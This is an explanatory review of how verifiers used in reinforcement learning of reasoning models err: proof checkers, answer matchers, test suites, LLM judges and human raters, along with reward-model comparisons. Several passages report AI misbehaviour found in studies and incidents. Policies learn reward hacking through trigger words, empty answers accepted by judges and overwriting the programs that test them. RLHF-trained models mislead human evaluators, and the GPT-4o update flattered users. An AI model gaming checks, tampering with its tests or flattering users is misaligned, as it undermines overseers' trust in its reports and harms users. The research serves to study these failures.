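Testing can't show that a checker has no bugs, so Breitner wanted a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false statement. His first attempt, begun on 30 July 2026, was a program that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It handled a good part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

This work produced a checker called con-leche. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets for which they are all true. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept one. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and needs 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

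Three assumptions remain. The first is that the set theory is consistent. The second is that the official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, has no bug that let an error in this particular proof through. The third is that Lean's compiler doesn't change the behavior of con-leche, which is itself a Lean program. To guard against a compiler error, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same error as Lean's.

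Since version 4.35.0, released in October 2026, Lean has come with four additional checkers, including nanoda, con-leche and con-ron, and one command runs a proof through all of them. They still have trouble with the largest AI-written projects, some of which exceed 50 million lines. But for a proof of normal size, the risk that a false statement gets past every checker is now far smaller than the risk that someone formalized the wrong statement.

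### Answer matchers reject too much

Most reasoning models are trained on verdicts from simple programs, such as answer matchers. An answer matcher's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the precision and recall of three widely used matchers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 8,000 model answers to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o judge whether each agreed with the answer key. GPT-4o's judgments agreed with those of two human annotators, with a kappa of 0.93, on a sample of 1,000 answers that included some general science. The matchers' precision was at least 0.99 on every mathematics dataset. The table gives their recall on answers from a strong reasoning model, with general science in the last column.

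| Matcher | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

In mathematics, average recall ranges from 0.86 for the VERL matcher, which mostly compares character strings, to 0.93 for the Hugging Face matcher, which can interpret mathematical notation. Even the best matcher rejects about one correct answer in fourteen. In general science, where answers have units or are written in words, the matchers reject between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

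Some of the rejected answers are clearly correct. In one problem, the key gave an angle as π/4, the model wrote 45°, and the matcher marked it wrong. In another, the key used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model wrote out the formula, n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. Programmers can add a rule for each case like this, but there will always be more cases. Huang and colleagues also found that recall is lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A matcher's error rate can therefore rise during training, even though the program stays the same.

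The accuracy of an automated verdict depends heavily on settings that few people look at. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four common configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correctly rewritten answers. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it should have been able to handle. A matcher that rejects one correct attempt at a problem is also more likely to reject other correct attempts at it, so a whole group of them can go unrewarded.

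The high precision depends on how many of the answers are correct to begin with. Suppose that half of 100 answers are correct and that a matcher has a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.99. It accepts 44 correct answers and, on average, 0.44 wrong ones, or about 0.9% of the wrong answers. On a hard problem where only 5 of 100 answers are correct, the same matcher, at the same rates, accepts 4.4 correct answers and about 0.84 wrong ones, so its precision drops to 84%. Under GRPO, a false positive does the most damage on hard problems. Such errors do occur. Gupta and Joshi mention a matcher that accepts any whole-number answer within 1 of the key if the key is 10,000 or more.

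The answer key can also be wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers collected answers that a matcher had marked wrong, intending to use them as examples of bad labels. On inspection, 16.4% were correct and had been marked wrong because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

### Test suites accept too much

Test suites tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. The Fibonacci function from earlier has to return 55 for the tenth number. If that is the only test, a program that returns 55 for every input will pass. More tests would catch it, but no finite list covers all possible inputs.

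An answer matcher accepts only answers it can confirm are right, so it rejects correct answers written in a form nobody foresaw. A test suite passes any program it can't show to be wrong, including one with a mistake that nobody thought to test for. A proof checker is like the answer matcher. It accepts only what it can confirm, so its mistakes on honest proofs are mostly rejections of correct ones, for example when checking runs out of time.

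Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of how accurate tests are. HumanEval is a well-known set of small programming problems. When researchers gave it 80 times as many tests, the models' success rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, because many programs that had passed were wrong. The original tests for MBPP, a similar set, accept 15.3% of the programs that a longer suite rejects, but only about half of those programs are wrong, so the longer suite also makes mistakes.

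Tests can also pass incorrect solutions on larger tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains real faults in open-source software and uses each project's own tests to decide whether a model has repaired them. On 28.5% of a sample of these tasks, an automated attacker that could revise its attempts found a repair that was known to be incorrect but still passed. With a single attempt, it succeeded on 18.4%. The attacker was deliberately searching for weak tests, so these figures indicate how often a policy that learned to do the same could pass with a bad repair, not how often an ordinary model does.

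Stricter tests are hard to write correctly. In the same study, a language model wrote new tests to close the gaps, and 61.9% of them were defective because they rejected the correct reference repair. A test that accepts only one way of solving the problem can reject correct solutions, just as an answer matcher with a narrow key can reject correct answers.

The table sets the verifiers side by side. It leaves out LLM judges, which have different weaknesses.

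| Verifier | What acceptance guarantees | Known error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, with a statement that experts have confirmed | The theorem has a valid proof, if the kernel is sound | No measured rate; developers fixed several soundness bugs in July and August 2026 |
| Proof checker, with a statement that a machine translated | The translated statement has a valid proof, if the kernel is sound | In one system that translates answers into Lean and proves them, 84.5% of accepted answers were correct (Gupta and Joshi) |
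| Answer matcher, mathematics | The final answer matches the key under the program's rules | Precision at least 0.99; average recall 0.86–0.93 (Huang and colleagues) |
| Answer matcher, general science | The final answer matches the key under the program's rules | Precision 0.98–1.00; recall 0.35–0.58 (Huang and colleagues) |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected results on the chosen tests | Known-incorrect repairs pass on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks when an attacker searches for them (Gupta and Joshi) |

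## What happens in training when the signal is wrong?

Answer matchers reject many correct answers, and test suites accept many wrong programs, but models still learn from both kinds of checker. How much an error harms training depends on whether it occurs at random or follows a pattern that the model can learn. The random case is simpler, and a short calculation predicts its effect.

### A model of random errors

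Let p be the verifier's false-positive rate and q its false-negative rate. Write r* for the reward an attempt deserves (1 if it is correct, 0 if it is wrong) and r for the reward it gets. A wrong attempt gets a 1 with probability p, and a correct attempt gets a 1 with probability 1 − q. One formula covers both cases:

E[r] = p + (1 − p − q) r*

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. If a share s of the attempts is correct, that average is p + (1 − p − q)s. A correct attempt therefore lies (1 − p − q)(1 − s) above the average, and a wrong one lies (1 − p − q)s below it. With a perfect verifier, the two distances would be 1 − s and s. The p at the front has cancelled out, and the errors have shrunk both distances by the same factor:

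J = 1 − p − q

In statistics, J is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that rewards correct and wrong attempts equally often, and negative for one that rewards wrong attempts more often. The derivation assumes that the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the attempt is correct, not on its wording, format or method.

Gupta and Joshi's survey cites error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. An LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. If J only affects the speed of learning, training takes about 12% longer with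 the rule-based checker than with a perfect verifier, and about twice as long with the LLM verifier.

A verifier can have a positive J and still give most of its rewards to wrong answers. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and 50 are correct. On average, the LLM verifier rewards 42 correct attempts and 319 wrong ones, so 88% of its rewards go to wrong answers. Learning still goes in the right direction on average, because the verifier rewards 84% of correct attempts and only 34% of wrong ones.

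GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when groups are large, the average advantage of correct attempts is J/σ higher than that of wrong ones. The table applies this formula to the two verifiers.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Perfect verifier | Rule checker | LLM verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 4.33 | 1.05 |
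| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.52 | 1.29 |

On the hard problem, the rule checker keeps 94% of the signal that a perfect verifier would give, and the LLM verifier keeps 23%. The LLM verifier's share rises to about 39% in groups of eight, because groups that small often contain no correct attempt for even a perfect verifier to reward.

### Does noise change only the speed?

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for the whole course of training. Let b be the probability that the policy's next attempt at a problem is wrong, and η the learning rate. In its simplest form, the equation is

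db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)²

Everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the policy improves or gets worse. If J is above 0, the policy makes fewer and fewer mistakes. At 0 it drifts, and below 0 it gets worse until it fails completely. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, noise affects how fast the policy learns, but a noisy verifier should eventually lead to the same accuracy as a perfect one.

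They tested this on Python programming by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 problems with eight attempts at each. During training, they flipped the test suite's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
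|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. In the two runs with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, which GRPO's formula also predicts. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, a group of eight answers gives about a quarter more signal if all the errors are false negatives than if they are all false positives.

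The claim that noise doesn't affect the final result is less secure. The noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped, so we can't tell whether they would have caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the claim more directly by training two smaller Qwen models on grade-school problems and varying the number of attempts per problem. The accuracy gap between noisy and clean rewards persisted even with substantially more compute.

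Rad and colleagues' theory gives one reason a gap might last. If training includes GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model, the policy settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J weakens the effect of the reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and proposes a correction based on estimates of p and q, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

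Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed every verdict on 40% of the questions, which lowered the average J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the verdicts on 30% of the questions, even though J was higher, at 0.4. So although J predicts the direction of learning reasonably well under random errors, it doesn't guarantee a good result for a particular model.

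### Errors that a policy can exploit

Most real verifiers make systematic errors. Cai and colleagues give the example of a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because its answer key has 1/3. It will make the same mistake every time, so a policy can learn to avoid it by simplifying fractions. A policy can likewise learn to trigger a false positive.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors of this kind. They used addition and subtraction of decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and introduced faults into the checker. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with four attempts at each problem. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the test problems at the sampling setting used in training. The table shows how many they solved with a single attempt after training.

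| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
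| Accepts any output with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points, though OLMo's fell by 13.5 when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers. The fixed format rule did almost no harm, because the models learned to use a different format. The last three faults did much more harm. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. From then on, nearly every attempt got a reward, so there were almost no differences in reward for GRPO to use, and learning stalled.

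The two word faults look alike, but they did different amounts of damage because the models learned different behavior along with each word. Models that learned to put the polite word at the start of an answer still did mostly correct arithmetic, so the fault only stopped their progress. The programming word destroyed the model's ability to do the task, because models learned to write something that looked like code and then make up its output.

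To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take all the outputs that contain the trigger and average the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given them. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are more often correct than the others. They then trained OLMo on 51 versions of the checker, each of which accepted anything that contained a particular three-word phrase. Four of these phrases show the pattern:

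| Conditional advantage | Share of outputs with the phrase before training | Share of correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

A phrase associated with correct work leads to a plateau, while one associated with bad work leads to collapse if it is common at the start. If the phrase associated with bad work is rarer, it can disappear before the policy learns to rely on it, as in the third row.

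J would not have predicted the collapse in the last row. Only 12.8% of outputs contained that phrase, so the checker accepted at most about 16% of wrong answers at the start, and J was at least 0.84, far higher than the LLM verifier's 0.502 on MATH-500. In another test, Egashira and colleagues changed a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one so that it accepted them on only one side. This lowered the initial error rate, but the models did worse, apparently because the reward now pushed them towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

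The theory can also predict too little learning. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected every answer in English. Its false-negative rate began close to 100%, so J was close to 0, and the theory predicts almost no learning. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to add text that made the language detector misidentify the language, and both then improved at arithmetic. The policy changes the error rates as it learns, so J at the start of training is a poor predictor of J later.

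An exploit has to work reliably for models to learn it. When the programming word earned a reward only half the time, the models ignored it and learned almost normally. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Occasionally using a perfect verifier can also help. Using one on every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

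These faults are artificial, and the task is simple. The pattern held across repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but an instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the programming word and so trained normally. Whether a model can exploit a verifier's error therefore depends on the model as well as the verifier.

### Gains from random rewards

A reward decided by a coin flip has p = q = 0.5, so J is 0 and the policy should learn nothing. But Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and most of the gains disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Researchers disagree about the cause.

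Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% rise, as is typical, a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, but one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. This could favour what the model already tends to do, even when rewards are random. Qwen's maths models tend to reason in a code-like style that often gives correct answers.

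A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random rewards, inverted rewards that favoured wrong answers, and rewards for matching the model's most common wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi summarise its main results. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. On this account, training on random rewards makes the model more likely to recall memorised answers.

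*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for that recall inside the network and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to memory. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also be true of any question the model had really learned to solve.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue against both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they estimate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Turning clipping off often improved the results, which is hard to explain if clipping causes the gains. They also found gains outside the Qwen maths models. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on random rewards both with and without clipping.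 Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply as training became unstable. A smaller Qwen maths model did not make similar gains, although its training data may have included the same test problems.

Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit from random rewards because the rewards do them less damage. In a group of G attempts with n correct, a perfect verifier gives the correct attempts a combined reward of n(G − n)/G above the average. The expected loss under random rewards is the same amount, so on average no training signal remains. The calculation can therefore explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve. The test on Llama is also confounded, because the paper describes both the model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500. Oertell and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, attribute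 the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards can make models worse.

The results on the new benchmark are the best evidence in this dispute, and they favour contamination as the explanation for the gains in Qwen's maths models. They don't explain every gain elsewhere. A higher score on an old benchmark doesn't show that the reward was accurate, so a run with random rewards is a useful control when comparing training signals.

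### Optimising for human approval

A model can exploit human judgement in the same way by learning to produce wrong answers that people accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect, using two tasks with known answers so they could check people's verdicts.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The team trained it against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In the second task, a model wrote programs. The team didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. They had noticed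 that people usually check programs with a few simple tests, and this reward matched human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts matched each other.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers and 10 students who knew Python to judge programs. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, while students earned between $1 and $9 per verdict, depending on their accuracy and confidence.

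| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after RLHF, but the models were hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the readers' judgments were less accurate than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. After training, the first model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. The second model's programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the students'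 own tests. When the team trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people much less often.

These evaluators were a poor signal by the standard of the noise model even before RLHF. They approved 30–47% of wrong outputs, similar to or worse than the LLM verifier on MATH-500. But they worked under time limits, while the trained experts who labelled the proof datasets had longer to look for mistakes. The programming result is also partly evidence against automated checks, because the model trained on a two-test suite and learned to pass it.

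In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and found major bugs that they say made the RLHF setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected the bugs for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they object that the study may not show this happening under normal conditions. Until someone repeats the other experiments with corrected code, the figures in the table are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

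Better evidence that approval can mislead training comes from an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version tried to please users by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, as well as flattering them.

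The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, but that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In its first statement, reproduced in the OpenAI forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that offline evaluations missed the problem before release, and that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Those tests measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally pass them. OpenAI's account shows approval rising in a deployed system while OpenAI's own judgement of the model's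 quality fell, but it isn't a controlled experiment and doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings alone.

A thumbs-up also differs from the verdicts in the noise model because it records whether a user liked an answer, and a user can sincerely like an answer that is bad for them. The rating is then accurate, and the mistake is using it to measure quality.

### Does the error rate matter less than the exploit?

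Evidence from verifiers in ordinary use agrees with Egashira and colleagues' experiments. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, MBPP's original tests accepted some wrong programs, which raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The share of these false positives did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit them.

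LLM judges have done worse. In one experiment, half of ten training runs on competition problems collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned within about 170 steps to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with a judge that writes out its reasoning. It was more accurate than the rule-based matcher on a fixed set of answers, but the policy learned to exploit it, and from about step 450 the reward no longer tracked true accuracy. Training against the matcher remained stable, even though the matcher rejected more correct answers.

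The error rate still matters when the policy can't exploit the errors. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Judges that were 81% accurate or less made a policy worse than before training, while those that were 92% accurate or more improved it.

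A verifier can also become less reliable as the policy gets stronger. One LLM verifier, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. In another experiment, eight models could each overwrite the program that tested them, but only two learned to do so. Developers therefore need to measure false positives on the policy's own outputs throughout training, and repeat the measurement for each new model.

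The reliability of a training signal therefore depends mainly on whether the policy can exploit its errors, and the error rate matters most for the errors it can't exploit. This supports answer matchers, though not for the usual reason. They make many mistakes, but most are rejections of correct answers, which a policy can learn to avoid by writing its answers differently. A proof checker makes far fewer mistakes, but a single bug that the policy can reach could still undo a training run whose J began at almost 1. The bug behind some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's reported proofs shows that a policy can find one. However, developers can fix a checker's bug and recheck every stored proof, whereas the habits that lead people to approve convincing wrong answers are much harder to correct.

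## Which signal trains better when the two are compared?

Most direct comparisons use the labels to train a reward model, which learns to judge solutions, but few go on to train a policy, which learns to write them. A signal that works well for the reward model can still work badly for the policy, because training a policy tends to expose mistakes in the reward model that a fixed test misses.

Researchers usually test a reward model in one of two ways. In a best-of-N test, the reward model picks one of N solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answer. In an error-location test such as ProcessBench, the reward model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, and its answer is compared with human labels. The training signal that does better on one test can do worse on the other.

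### Human step labels against final answers

The first thorough comparison came from DeepMind in 2022. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* reports experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The team trained policies as well as reward models. Most of the policies first imitated human-written solutions and then went through expert iteration, learning from the best of their own attempts. The team tried three ways of choosing those attempts:

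- **Final answers:** keep a solution if its answer matches the key.
- **Outcome reward model:** keep the best of 96 solutions according to a model that learned from final answers alone.
- **Process reward model:** build a solution one step at a time, keeping the best of 96 candidate steps according to a model that learned from human step labels.

In the last two columns of the table, a reward model chose among 96 solutions. The last row used the process reward model, and the other rows used the outcome reward model.

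| Policy training | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, chosen from 96 | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.1% | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Human step labels gave no clear advantage over automated ones. The last column is too noisy to rank the methods, since the figure for the process reward model ranges from 0.5% to 7.1% depending on whether one annotator or both must object. The team also picked the best of five training rounds by its results on the test problems, which makes every trained version look better than it is.

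Human-written solutions made more difference. When the policy started from five worked examples instead of imitation and trained on final answers, 19.8% of its right answers contained a wrong step. The figure was 11.4% for the policy that only imitated people, although the two gave about the same share of wrong answers. (Both figures come from majority voting, without a reward model.)

One of these solutions calculates how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly gets 6 masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get the right answer, 12.

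Training against the outcome reward model, rather than directly on final answers, removed many such errors. Without imitation, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The reward model was never trained on step labels, yet its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. The team suspects that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer, and warns that this may not hold outside mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a method on the same tendency. Its reward model labels every step and judges the whole solution, but training rewards only the overall judgment.

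The DeepMind comparison also used very uneven amounts of data. People labelled 1,560 solutions, while the outcome reward model learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems. The process reward model started from the outcome model's parameters, so the experiment tested what a small set of human labels adds to a much larger set of automated ones.

Lightman and colleagues had far more human labels, the 800,000 in PRM800K, and harder problems. They trained only reward models and left the policy alone. On 500 problems from MATH, their process reward model chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time from 1,860 attempts per problem. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. The gap persisted on 234 questions from exams too recent to be in the training data, with 100 attempts at each:

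| Method of choosing | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 61.3% |

The training sets differed here too. The outcome model learned from a random sample of solutions, more than ten times as many as the process model, which learned mostly from convincing wrong ones. To remove this difference, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Step labels worked best at every dataset size, followed by whole-solution labels that took the reasoning into account, then final-answer checks. So it helps to show where a solution went wrong and to avoid rewarding right answers reached by bad reasoning.

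In this controlled test, though, the large process reward model supplied both the step labels and the verdicts on reasoning, because human labels would have cost too much. The model was trained on human annotations, but the labels it produced are not themselves human judgements.

Lightman and colleagues think their results are compatible with DeepMind's. In their data, a few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels become the better signal as more are added. They also found that on the easiest problems, the outcome model's choices got slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scores too highly. The process model did not have this problem.

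### Step labels from sampled continuations

If step labels are better but human annotators are expensive, a program might produce the labels instead. *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the annotator with a language model, called a completer, that finishes the solution several times from a given step. The step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.

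The team labelled about 440,000 solutions in this way, with eight continuations per step. On MATH, the resulting reward model chose better solutions than one trained on the human-labelled PRM800K. But the automated dataset was four times as large. Also, GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, while Llama models wrote the test solutions, so the human labels were for a different kind of writing.

The method measures whether a step can lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. In the mask problem, a completer that continues from "there are 2 days in a day" and the product 12 will almost certainly answer 12, so the continuations succeed and the wrong step gets a positive label.

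A strong completer can also repair a mistake. If it recovers from a certain wrong step 20% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 59% with four continuations (1 − 0.8⁴) and 83% with eight. This would explain why label accuracy on 160 steps that the team labelled by hand declined from 86% as the number of continuations grew beyond four. Sound steps can also get the wrong label. If the completer solves a hard problem from a sound step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations will fail in 66% of cases.

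Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared sampled labels with the human labels in ProcessBench. The sampled labels tended to place the error too early when the completer rarely solved the problem, and too late when a strong completer usually solved it.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team compared three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on sampled labels, on an LLM judge's labels for the same solutions, and on PRM800K. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones.

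| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best of 8, average | ProcessBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels were clearly the best for locating errors, with less than a third of the data. In the best-of-8 test, the order of the last three rows reverses, but the differences are small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2, higher than all four.

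The reversal may occur because a best-of-8 test gives full marks to a right answer with bad reasoning, so a reward model can lose marks by correctly rejecting such a solution. When Zhang and colleagues looked at solutions of this kind in ProcessBench, the reward model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of them on average, compared with 3.8% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

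On grade-school problems, Qwen's sampled labels gave a higher score than the human labels in PRM800K, 74.0 against 68.2. The human labels had their largest advantage on OlympiadBench, at 50.7 against 19.4, even though PRM800K's problems all come from the easier MATH collection. Some of the human advantage may come from GPT-4's solutions rather than from the people who labelled them, because only the comparison between continuations and the LLM judge used the same solutions.

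Automated labels are much better when two methods have to agree on them. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the LLM judge put the first error in the same place, about 40% of them. A reward model trained on this smaller dataset was about as good as one trained on the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on more data, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a model trained on the human-labelled PRM800K. This doesn't show that the filtered labels are more accurate than human ones, because the filtered dataset was several times larger.

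Without using a stronger judge, Ding and colleagues trained a reward model that averaged 59.1, beating the one trained on PRM800K's human labels. They favoured problems that the completer usually solved and softened the labels just before each reported error. Their model tied on Omni-MATH but scored lower on OlympiadBench (45.9 against 50.7), where it accepted only 47.8% of sound solutions, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on human labels. However, the labels were very cheap, at about half a cent per solution. The whole dataset of 197,000 solutions took 374.5 GPU-hours, priced here at $3 an hour.

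### Step labels from formal reasoning

A formal checker can judge a step without considering what follows it. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called FoVer. Language models wrote formal solutions, then the proof assistant Isabelle and the logic solver Z3 labelled 40,000 steps.

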